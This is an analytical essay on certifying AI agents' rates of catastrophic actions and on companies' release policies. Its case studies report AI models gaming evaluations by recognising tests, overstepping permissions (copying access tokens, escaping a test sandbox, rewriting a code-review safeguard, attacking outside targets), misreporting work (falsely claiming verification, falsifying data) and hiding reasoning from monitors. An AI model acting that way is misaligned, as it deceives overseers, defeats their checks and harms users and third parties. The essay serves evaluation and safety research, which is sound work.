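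A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge, so developers also look for "metagaming", their word for reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work. Williams and colleagues found it in 62% to 76% of sessions in two groups of alignment tests, but in about 0.1% of real conversations and a slightly smaller share of replayed ones. OpenAI found more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5 on a set of conventional tests, but very little in replayed traffic. These results are a strong argument for building tests from real work.

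It may become harder to make tests realistic enough. The AI Security Institute gave models pairs of sessions, one from real use and one a synthetic imitation, and asked which was real. Mythos 5 was right 84% of the time, compared with 60% for the older Claude Opus 4.7. In the institute's main test, Mythos 5 never mentioned that it might be in a test, but the institute could not rule out that a model acts on such a suspicion without writing it down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its risk assessment that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

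If A recognised 90% of its test runs as tests and never did damage in those, its measured rate would be 1 in 10,000, the same as B's true rate. Its chance of passing the 2,000-run veto would rise from 13.5% to 82%.

A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in deployment. OpenAI points out that a model may be careless because it believes that nothing in its environment is real. In a simulated vending business run by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, Claude Fable 5 fixed prices with competitors while describing this as unethical even in a simulation. It also reasoned that it could skip paying a customer who was only part of the simulation. Such a model might still mistake real work for a test, and its carelessness would then do real harm.

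### Graders and rare events

Nobody can read 100,000 agent sessions closely, so a language model usually does the grading. A small rate of false alarms can then swamp the signal. Suppose a grader catches 90% of catastrophic actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs. In 100,000 runs of each configuration, the organisation would see roughly these numbers:

| Configuration | Catastrophic actions | Caught | False alarms | Total flagged |
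|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| D | 5 | 4.5 | 100 | 104.5 |

B causes ten times as many catastrophic actions as C but has only 8% more flags, a difference that chance could easily hide. People can check the flagged runs and remove the false alarms, but this won't find the catastrophic actions that the grader missed. If the grader misses half of them, 30,000 apparently clean runs support only the claim that the rate is at most 1 in 5,000.

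OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be less precise for rare behaviour. Its check after release also does not test the graders, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the measured rate it is compared with. If the graders never notice a kind of deception, both numbers would be zero and the forecast would appear perfectly accurate.

Graders for deception and similar misbehaviour depend on reading the model's reasoning, which models may learn to disguise. OpenAI measures how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 1.3% of the time and GPT-5.5 0.4%. The rates are low but rising. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at controlling its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected, and treats this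 as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### When use changes after release

Even a perfect measurement of how often an agent misbehaves on last year's tasks can mispredict how often it will misbehave on next year's. Williams and colleagues isolated this effect by having GPT-5.4 respond both to its predecessor's conversations and to its own. The change in conversations alone would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5, much less than the errors from an unrealistic simulation. They also found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between successive models, although OpenAI had changed the models' instructions during those periods. They suggest replaying the most recent conversations.

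These results come from one chat service and a series of similar models. The shift is likely to be larger when an organisation trusts a new agent with different work, as in Anthropic's mountain guide comparison. If it replaces A with B and gives B access to production systems that A never had, it has no past tasks of that kind to replay. Attackers also adapt to a new agent, and the records can't include their future attempts.

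Measurement therefore has to continue after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure probability among real queries, which could give a warning before the first failure. Counting failures also works better on real tasks, because their realism is not in doubt. At 100,000 tasks a year, the organisation would reach 30,000 in under four months, and if none involved a catastrophic action, that would support a rate of at most 1 in 10,000. But its customers would bear the risk during that time, and B has a 95% chance of taking at least one catastrophic action in those 30,000 tasks.

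## How can one choose among many tested configurations without being misled by luck?

The more configurations an organisation tests, the more likely it is that at least one will look safe by luck. Suppose it tries 20 variants of A, all with a true tail rate of 1 in 1,000, and runs each on 2,000 tasks. Each variant has a 13.5% chance of finishing without a catastrophic action, but the chance that at least one of the 20 will is about 95%. If the organisation judges safety by these results alone, it will almost always find a variant that seems safe, even though none of them is.

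Replacing one of the 20 with a good candidate, C, hardly helps. If the organisation then picks the configuration with the highest mean score among those with clean records, it still picks a dangerous variant about 94% of the time, because every dangerous variant completes more tasks than C.

### The winner's curse

Luck also distorts comparisons of mean scores. If 20 configurations each succeed on 85% of tasks in the long run, and the organisation tests each on 100 tasks, the highest score will average about 92%. The winner of a noisy comparison has usually been lucky as well as good, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

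Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much selection inflates test scores when language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed test. With a 16-question test, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on that test than on questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported improvement, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

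Fresh tests also reveal when a good safety record was due to luck. The organisation could pick a winner after 2,000 runs and then test it on 30,000 new tasks, a test that a variant of A would almost never pass. But if the winner fails and the organisation then tries the runner-up, and after that the next in line, it is again giving many candidates a chance to pass by luck.

### Learn Then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, proposed a general solution. Applied to agents, it has five steps:

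1. Fix the list of N candidates, the limit on risk α, and the acceptable chance of error δ, for example 5%.
2. For each candidate, state the hypothesis that its risk exceeds the limit.
3. Run each candidate on tasks that played no part in designing it, and calculate a p-value. This is the probability of a record at least as good as the observed one if the true risk were exactly at the limit.
4. Correct for the number of candidates. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, passes a candidate only if its p-value is at most δ/N.
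5. Choose freely among the candidates that pass.

For k catastrophic actions in n independent runs, the p-value is the binomial probability

p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k)

With no catastrophic actions in n runs, the binomial formula gives (1 − α)ⁿ, the quantity behind the 3/n bound. For rare failures, this formula needs far fewer runs than Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that also handles graded losses. Certifying a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs with the binomial formula and about 150 million with Hoeffding's inequality.

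The correction works because each unacceptable candidate has at most a δ/N chance of passing, so the chance that any of them passes is at most δ. This holds even if the candidates' results are correlated because they all ran on the same tasks. So, with at least 95% probability, all the candidates that pass are within the limit. The organisation can use the same data to choose the passing candidate with the best mean score without weakening the guarantee on risk. The guarantee does not cover that mean score, which may still be inflated.

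With 20 candidates, δ/N is 0.25%, and certifying a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 60,000 clean runs for each candidate. In general:

clean runs per candidate ≈ ln(N/δ) / α

The number of clean runs needed per candidate grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, from 30,000 for one candidate to 60,000 for 20 and 90,000 for 400. The main obstacle is the total, which rises from 30,000 runs to 1.2 million for 20 candidates and 36 million for 400.

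A longer test can tolerate a few failures. Suppose the organisation runs each of its four configurations 100,000 times with a limit of 1 in 10,000. Each configuration's share of the error allowance is 1.25%, so it passes with at most three catastrophic actions:

| Configuration | Expected catastrophic actions in the test | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Practically zero |
| B | 10 | 1% |
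| C | 1 | 98% |
| D | 5 | 27% |

When the tail rates were known, the organisation chose B under this limit. Now that it must prove them, it usually ends up with C and completes 6,000 fewer tasks a year. B's rate is exactly at the limit, and a configuration's rate must be well below the limit to have a good chance of passing.

### Testing in a fixed order

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a method that needs no correction. The organisation puts the candidates in order before it sees the test data, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first one that fails. It can certify an unacceptable candidate only if the first unacceptable one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

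If the order is C, D, B, A, each configuration can now have up to four catastrophic actions in 100,000 runs and still pass, and D's chance of certification rises from 27% to 44%. Any order is valid, but if A comes first, it fails and the organisation certifies nothing.

In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) use one part of the data to choose the order in which they test configurations on the other part. On the first part, they estimate every configuration's results, discard the configurations that are not Pareto-efficient, and rank the rest from most to least likely to pass. They then test these in order on the second part until one fails. Among those that pass, they choose the best on whatever criterion has no limit.

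The group applied this to BERT, an early language model, on five tasks such as classifying news articles. The 6,480 configurations differed in how much of the model's computation they skipped. The group wanted to minimise computation while limiting the loss of accuracy. Among the methods that controlled the risk, Pareto Testing found the configurations that used the least computation, at every limit and on every task. On one task where the researchers checked violations in detail, methods without the correction exceeded the limit more often than the permitted 10% of the time.

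*Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of configurations that need testing. Bayesian optimisation uses the results of configurations already tried to predict the results of others and choose what to try next. The guided version concentrates on configurations whose measured risk is just low enough to pass, because those with much lower risk give up performance unnecessarily and those with higher risk will probably fail. For example, with a risk limit of 5%, an error allowance of 10% and 5,000 test cases, a configuration passes if its measured risk is at most 3.5%. In a similar experiment on skipping computation, 50 evaluations matched a grid of more than 6,000 configurations.

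Both experiments limited ordinary errors, which are numerous even in a small sample. Catastrophic actions are much rarer, so these methods would have far less data to use. After 2,000 runs each, B, C and D would most likely all have no catastrophic actions on record, so the first part of the data would be almost useless for ordering them. An organisation would do better to order them by what it knows of their design, starting with those that have the fewest permissions.

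*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) reviews a later method that uses such knowledge to arrange candidates in a graph, with those expected to be more reliable first, and tests along several branches at once. In the paper's example, the candidates were 100 prompts for classifying film reviews with Llama-3-8B, and the error limit was 20%. Another language model predicted which prompts would be more reliable. The method found shorter acceptable prompts than Learn Then Test or Pareto Testing.

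However, its guarantee is weaker, because it limits only the expected share of unacceptable candidates on the final list, here to 10%. A list of ten with one dangerous agent is acceptable under this rule, but that agent may well have the highest mean score, in which case the organisation will choose it every time. The stricter guarantee is the right one for an organisation that will deploy a single agent.

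### Stopping early

In all these methods, the organisation must fix the length of the test in advance. If it keeps checking the p-value and stops as soon as a candidate passes, it gives luck extra chances. Farzaneh and Simeone describe an adaptive version of Learn Then Test that allows such checks by treating the test as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the candidate is safe. Each run multiplies the stake by

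1 + μ(α − loss)

where the loss is 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 otherwise, and μ is the size of the bet. If the true risk is at the limit or above it, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A stake of 20 therefore certifies the candidate with an error allowance of 5%, whenever it happens.

With a limit of 1 in 10,000 and μ = 0.5, every clean run adds 0.005% to the stake and every catastrophic action halves it. The stake reaches 20 after about 60,000 clean runs, and each catastrophic action adds about 14,000 more. With the largest permitted bet, it would reach 20 in 30,000 clean runs, but one catastrophic action would wipe it out. Betting therefore doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to rule out a rare failure. It does reduce the number used on bad candidates, since A's stake would nearly vanish within a few thousand runs and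 the organisation could use the remaining runs to test C.

### Guarantees for tail measures

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to CVaR. A language model writes several responses to each prompt, an automatic scorer rates how harmful they are, and a filter removes those that score above a threshold. People also rate a sample of the responses. The method then picks the loosest threshold at which an upper estimate of the CVaR of the human ratings stays within the limit. If no response passes the filter, the model declines to answer.

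The guarantee holds even if the scorer disagrees with people, which is useful because human ratings are expensive. But the theorem is exact only as the sample becomes infinitely large, and it assumes ratings that vary continuously, so it does not suit catastrophes recorded as yes or no. If a test produces no catastrophes, the estimated spread of the losses is zero, and an agent would pass after ten runs as readily as after 30,000.

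*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) addresses changing conditions by adjusting a threshold from round toround. Its experiments include model responses that become more toxic over time. Learning from losses as they occur is reasonable when a loss is a rude answer, but much less so when it is a deleted database.

### Repeated tasks and forgotten candidates

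The p-values above assume independent runs, but tests of agents often include many attempts at the same tasks, which breaks this assumption. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied how much agent grading an automatic judge can take over while its error rate stays within a limit. One of their collections had eight attempts at each of 32 web tasks. A standard certificate that treated the attempts as independent allowed the judge to decide 98% of the cases. When the researchers drew new samples of tasks from the collection, the judge's error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the samples, compared with the promised 5%.

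Using only one attempt per task restores independence, but Gan and colleagues could certify nothing this way in any of their seven collections. They instead resample whole tasks, with all the attempts at each, and check how often the error rate stays within the limit. In simulations, the guarantee held with as few as 20 tasks, although they have no proof that it always will. *AgentS4D* (2026), which compares 20 pairings of models and harnesses, calculates its margins of error in a similar way because its 328 cases come from only 76 source tasks.

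Resampling a record with no failures can't show how likely failure is, because every new sample will also have none. For rare catastrophic actions, it is more cautious to count different tasks than to count runs. Certifying a rate below 1 in 10,000 then takes 30,000 different tasks without a failure, however often the agent repeats each one.

The number of candidates is also easy to undercount. A team may adjust an agent's instructions 100 times, checking the same test results each time, and then submit the best 20 versions for certification on those results. The correction must cover all 100 versions, and any others the team would have tried if the results had been different. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) shows how large the undercount can be when an AI agent analyses data. In a reanalysis of a well-known study of minimum wages, the agent corrected for the 26 analyses it had run.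 Across replays on other versions of the data, it reported 129 different analyses. A correction based only on the tests actually run has no general guarantee of being valid. Testing the final candidates on new tasks avoids the problem, because the earlier adjustments could not have been based on the new results.

### What the guarantee covers

In symbols, the guarantee of Learn Then Test is:

P(risk of the chosen configuration ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

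If the organisation repeated the whole process many times with new test data, it would choose an unacceptable configuration at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that 95% of certified agents are acceptable. If all 20 candidates are variants of A, certificates will be rare, but every one will be a mistake. The 5% limit also applies to each selection separately, so a company that selects a new agent every month could have up to a 46% chance of choosing an unacceptable one at least once a year.

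The risk in the formula is the average over tasks like those in the test. Farzaneh and Simeone list changes between testing and use as an open problem for the whole field. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) advises recalibrating in each new environment, because the error rate there can rise without limit and the old threshold won't show it. Attackers deliberately look for tasks on which the agent fails, so the tasks it faces in use may no longer resemble those in the test.

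The guarantee also doesn't cover harms that nobody measured. Farzaneh and Simeone illustrate this with a simulated wireless network that had limits on delay for two classes of traffic. When Learn Then Test controlled the delay for the first class only, the second class exceeded its limit in 83% of the trials. Pareto Testing with both limits kept both delays under control. An organisation can likewise set separate limits for deleted data and leaked passwords when testing agents, and use the larger of the two p-values for each candidate. This needs no further correction for the number of limits, because a candidate passes only if it meets all of them.

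### When no candidate passes

Learn Then Test can return an empty list, in which case both Pareto Testing and the guided search select no configuration. The guarantee depends on this option, because a procedure that always had to select a configuration could not limit its errors when every candidate was dangerous.

The list may be empty because the evidence is too weak, even if some candidates are safe. C has a 45% chance of failing a test that requires 60,000 clean runs, even though its tail rate is a tenth of the limit. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for approving changes to an agent. The organisation declares a maximum level of harm and a minimum success rate in advance. If the data settle whether the changed agent meets both, the organisation approves or rejects the change. Otherwise, it states what further evidence would settle the matter. To continue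 testing, it needs fresh data or a method such as the bets above, because extending an ordinary test until a candidate passes would invalidate the guarantee.

Keeping the current system in the meantime makes sense only if that system is reasonably safe. Suppose the organisation already uses A, and tests have failed to show that C's rate of catastrophic actions is below 1 in 10,000. Staying with A means about 100 catastrophic actions a year. The organisation could instead test whether C is safer than A. If it knows that A's rate is 1 in 1,000, this takes only about 3,000 runs without a catastrophic action. C could then replace A, even though it has not been shown to meet the stricter limit.

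For the guided search, Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues suggest that users choose limits that look achievable from the first configurations tried. This is statistically sound because the final test uses separate data, and it makes sense for limits on computation or ordinary accuracy. For catastrophic harm, however, it would make the acceptable amount of harm depend on how good the available agents are.

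Narrowing an agent's permissions is usually a better response. Zhao and colleagues mention an AI provider that separated its development databases from its production databases only after an agent had deleted production data. With the databases separated, the organisation only has to check that the separation works, which is far easier than measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000. The restricted agent then needs its own test for the harms that remain possible and for whether it still completes enough tasks to be worth using.

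## How do AI companies decide in practice?

Learn Then Test needs a limit on risk, such as 1 in 10,000, before testing begins. The companies that build the most capable models publish policies on when a model is safe enough to release, but few of these policies include a numerical limit. A developer also usually has one new model to consider, rather than four finished agents to choose between. It must decide whether to release the new model, to whom and with what safeguards, while the previous model stays on sale. Its risk acceptance criterion is the condition under which it treats the risk as low enough to go ahead.

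### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, such as by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it would create an unprecedented kind of threat, such as by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help.

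OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, the same condition already applies during development. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so its framework requires it to halt further development until it has.

This is a threshold rule in two stages. A model that crosses a capability threshold is still allowed if the risk remaining after safeguards stays within a limit. On paper the rule is non-compensatory, because no amount of usefulness makes up for exceeding that limit. But the limit isn't quantified. "Sufficiently" could mean a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, so two careful readers could disagree about whether the same model passes.

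OpenAI sets the limit case by case. A group of its leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards for each model but has no veto. Top management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The framework also concerns much larger disasters than those in the running example. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Deleting one company's only database falls far below that threshold, so an agent with A's tail rate of 1 in 1,000 would not break any rule in the framework. OpenAI has other safeguards against lesser harms, but the framework doesn't limit how often those harms may happen.

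### Acceptable levels in Europe

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to write down their criteria for accepting risk. For each kind of large-scale risk, a signatory defines tiers, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached. The signatory then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead with the model only if the risk meets the criteria.

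The Code requires a threshold rule but lets each company propose the threshold. This was probably easier to agree on than one number for every company, and regulators can question a written standard. However, two companies can both comply while accepting very different levels of risk.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from 2026, explains how the company meets the Code and a Californian law on advanced AI. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The top two of its three tiers for cyberattacks closely match High and Critical. If the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

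The acceptable level is again not given as a number, and OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This judgement is stricter than it sounds, because OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Learn Then Test also puts the burden of proof on showing that the risk is acceptable.

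Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure. The September 2025 version defines "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A governance body inside the company must find the argument adequate before the model's general release, so here too the company itself decides what is acceptable.

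### Anthropic's move towards weighing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also began in 2023 as a threshold rule. Under its second version, a model that reached a capability threshold had to have safeguards that Anthropic had described in advance. According to the company's public log of the policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026), it judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

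Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models together, and a roadmap of safety goals. It also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. When it decides whether to go ahead, it weighs the benefits against the costs. In its simplest form, that means going ahead if:

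benefit > probability of catastrophe × harm

This brings the policy closer to a compensatory rule, because a large enough benefit can justify a risk that a fixed limit would forbid. Such a rule can count a model's benefits to people who defend computer systems, and it has no fixed cutoff for risk. It also has the weaknesses of any weighted score, such as its dependence on whose benefits count. The company that does the weighing also earns money from the release.

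Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May. Version 3.1 clarified that the threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. It also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require a pause. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints members of Anthropic's board, ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. None of the changes in the log sets a numerical limit on overall risk.

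The outside reviews matter because the reports are hard for other readers to check. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 runs to more than 100 pages and has an appendix that the company redacted in full. The reports also cover models that Anthropic keeps for its own use, which a rule that applied only to releases would not cover. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, discusses an unreleased "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that the company may be holding it back because it is specialised for internal work, or because it is too capable or dangerous to release.

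### xAI's numbers

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, did put numbers in its risk management framework of August 2025. It would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. The model also had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone pressures it to lie.

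These are threshold rules, and an outsider with the same questions could check them. The first takes little testing. If a model refuses 59 independent restricted queries in a row, that supports a failure rate below 1 in 20 with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

The limits are easy to check partly because they are loose. If a model answers 5% of restricted queries and its answers are independent, someone who tries 20 different requests has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A model can lie in 49% of the MASK tests and still pass. MASK is designed to provoke lies, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower, but the test does not measure how much lower.

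The limits also apply to how often a model answers dangerous questions, which is a step towards harm rather than the harm itself. This can be sensible, because such answers are common enough in tests to count, unlike attacks with biological weapons. But to estimate the risk from the answer rate, xAI would need to know how many people ask such questions in earnest and how many could carry out an attack with the answer. The rate also depends on which questions are in the test. Adding many crude requests that every model refuses would lower it without making anybody safer.

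### When a rival's release loosens the limit

Some policies let a company relax its safeguards because of what its competitors do. The OpenAI framework has a section on "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

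Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar provision in a footnote. If a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that its contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

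A small calculation shows the reasoning. Suppose an attacker first tries a rival's unprotected model, which is enough for an attack with probability t, and then turns to the company's model, which is enough with probability s. If the two are independent, the company's model increases the chance of an attack by:

s × (1 − t)

With no rival model, t is 0, and a company that accepts an added risk of one percentage point must keep s at 1% or less. If t is 90%, s can rise to 10% within the same limit, so the company's safeguards may fail ten times as often even though its own model has not changed. If the rival later repairs its model, the company's weak safeguards could add as much as ten percentage points of risk.

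OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents a direct race to the bottom. But the least careful company still sets the level of protection that the others have to beat, and a rival's model that OpenAI would never release can change which model OpenAI does release. This is another case of an unchosen option affecting the choice, and here a competitor adds the option. If many companies reason this way in turn, the result is what Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog".

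The reasoning applies much better to misuse than to accidents. An attacker who can get a weapon recipe from one model doesn't need a second model, but an agent that deletes databases does new damage wherever it runs. If a competitor already sells an agent like A, a company that releases another cannot say that the harm has already happened, because its own customers will lose data. It can reply that these customers would otherwise have bought the competitor's agent. In that case, selling them B would prevent 90 catastrophic actions per 100,000 tasks, which is a reason to release B rather than a copy of A.

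### GPT-5.6 Sol: worse, but rarely

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, is the clearest published example of a model performing better on average but misbehaving more often. Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5, but in replayed coding sessions it more often took level-3 actions, which a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use by its own staff.

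Besides the deleted virtual machines, the system card describes a case in which a user asked Sol to keep a job running, but the job could not read its files in the cloud. Sol searched hidden stores of login details, copied access tokens to another machine and restarted the job, all without permission. In another case, Sol edited a research draft to say that someone had computed and verified an equation, although it knew this was false. Both actions would have made the work look more successful to someone who did not check.

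None of this could trigger a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, because the thresholds depend on what a model can do, not on how often it oversteps. Sol counted as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, which called for safeguards against misuse. OpenAI dealt with the overstepping separately. It relied on the finding that absolute rates stayed low, advised users to supervise the agent on long tasks, and made the behaviour a major focus of its research.

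The company reasoned the same way about disallowed content. It forecast that the rate of prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, called the absolute rate low, and concluded that the model met its "safety bar". This is in effect a threshold rule that allows deterioration as long as the total rate stays below an unstated limit. Sol would have failed under the stricter rule that Rabanser and colleagues use, which allows no deterioration in safety.

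A later simulation indicates what "low" meant. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks in preparation for the next model, Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above, a rate of 0.135%, or about one in 740 tasks. At that rate, the 100,000 tasks a year in the running example would produce about 135 flags. This is more than A's 100 catastrophic actions, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because many level-3 actions are far from catastrophic. The simulation also covered only the last response in each task, so the rate for whole tasks could be higher. Although this rate is low for a single user who watches the agent, it is noticeable for a large organisation that runs the agent unwatched.

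OpenAI gave users a more persistent agent, Sol, with more safeguards. Sol's protections against cyberattacks blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones. They also interfered with harmless work, so OpenAI let people retry a blocked request on a less capable model. By default, Sol also came with a confirmation policy, an instruction on when the agent should stop and ask. In simulated offices, with ambiguous requests designed to cause mistakes, adding this instruction without any change to the model cut Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%.

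Twelve days after the system card appeared, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious case, which happened during testing rather than ordinary use. Several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented this. Organisations that test models with the safeguards off do not have that protection.

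### GPT-6 Astra: a pause, then a release

In early August, while it was still dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI faced the rule for Critical models for the first time. After a few days of tests on its next model, Astra, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would pause work on Astra wherever that work did not yet meet new security requirements.

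OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and Astra's possible rating as reasons for slowing down, though some accounts attribute the two-week pause to the rating alone. OpenAI later said the pause came in the aftermath of the incident. It covered reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's training. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

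During the pause, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring. In the new system, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. A likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts staff, who should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This gives staff a veto over the model's actions, with stopping as the default. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

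On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Two days later it released the model to a limited set of organisations, and to paying customers within days, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The most advanced cybersecurity functions remained limited to a small group of testers.

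Whether the halt rule worked depends on how one reads it. It delayed parts of development at considerable cost, which is more than many critics of voluntary policies expected. But it required a halt only until OpenAI had specified what a Critical model needs, and work that met the new controls continued throughout. The rule did not commit OpenAI in advance to any standard of proof, and the company wrote the requirements itself in a few weeks, after the model had been built.

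Astra oversteps less often than Sol in OpenAI's tests:

| Test | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or a denied permission | 64% | 19% |
| Unwanted outcome in simulated office work, with the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Flags at level 3 or above in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI attributes the progress to changes throughout training, including the composition of the training data and more careful grading of the model's behaviour. OpenAI wrote the first two tests after Astra's training had ended, using situations designed to tempt the model. The relative improvement is smallest in the replayed coding tasks, which are closest to real work. Astra still overstepped in these tasks when it was asked to deploy an urgent change and rewrote a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code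 to go live. It also received more flags than Sol for searching for login details.

Astra's misbehaviour is harder for people to detect than Sol's, a difference that comparing mean scores and tail rates leaves out. Astra reveals less incriminating information in its written reasoning and can control that reasoning better. When told to, it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. This also affects the flag counts in the last row of the table, because they come from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's level-3 actions but only 42% of Astra's, the table would show these counts even if both models overstepped equally often.

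OpenAI has some evidence against such an extreme reading. Many highly destructive actions are visible without access to the model's reasoning, and the improvement persisted, with 57% fewer flags, in tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a possible test. The company regards the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as the second layer. That order is defensible, but the company relies partly on monitoring to measure alignment.

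Outside testers were more cautious. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by building trust with the maintainers of a software project to slip malicious code into it. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The news site Transformer commented that the supposedly most aligned model had been quick to do what people had feared all month. The institute warns that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and might behave differently if it believed the targets were real.

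Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days to test OpenAI's model Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But 41% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, and 51% at the highest, mentioned that the model might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. OpenAI released Astra and included these findings in its system card.

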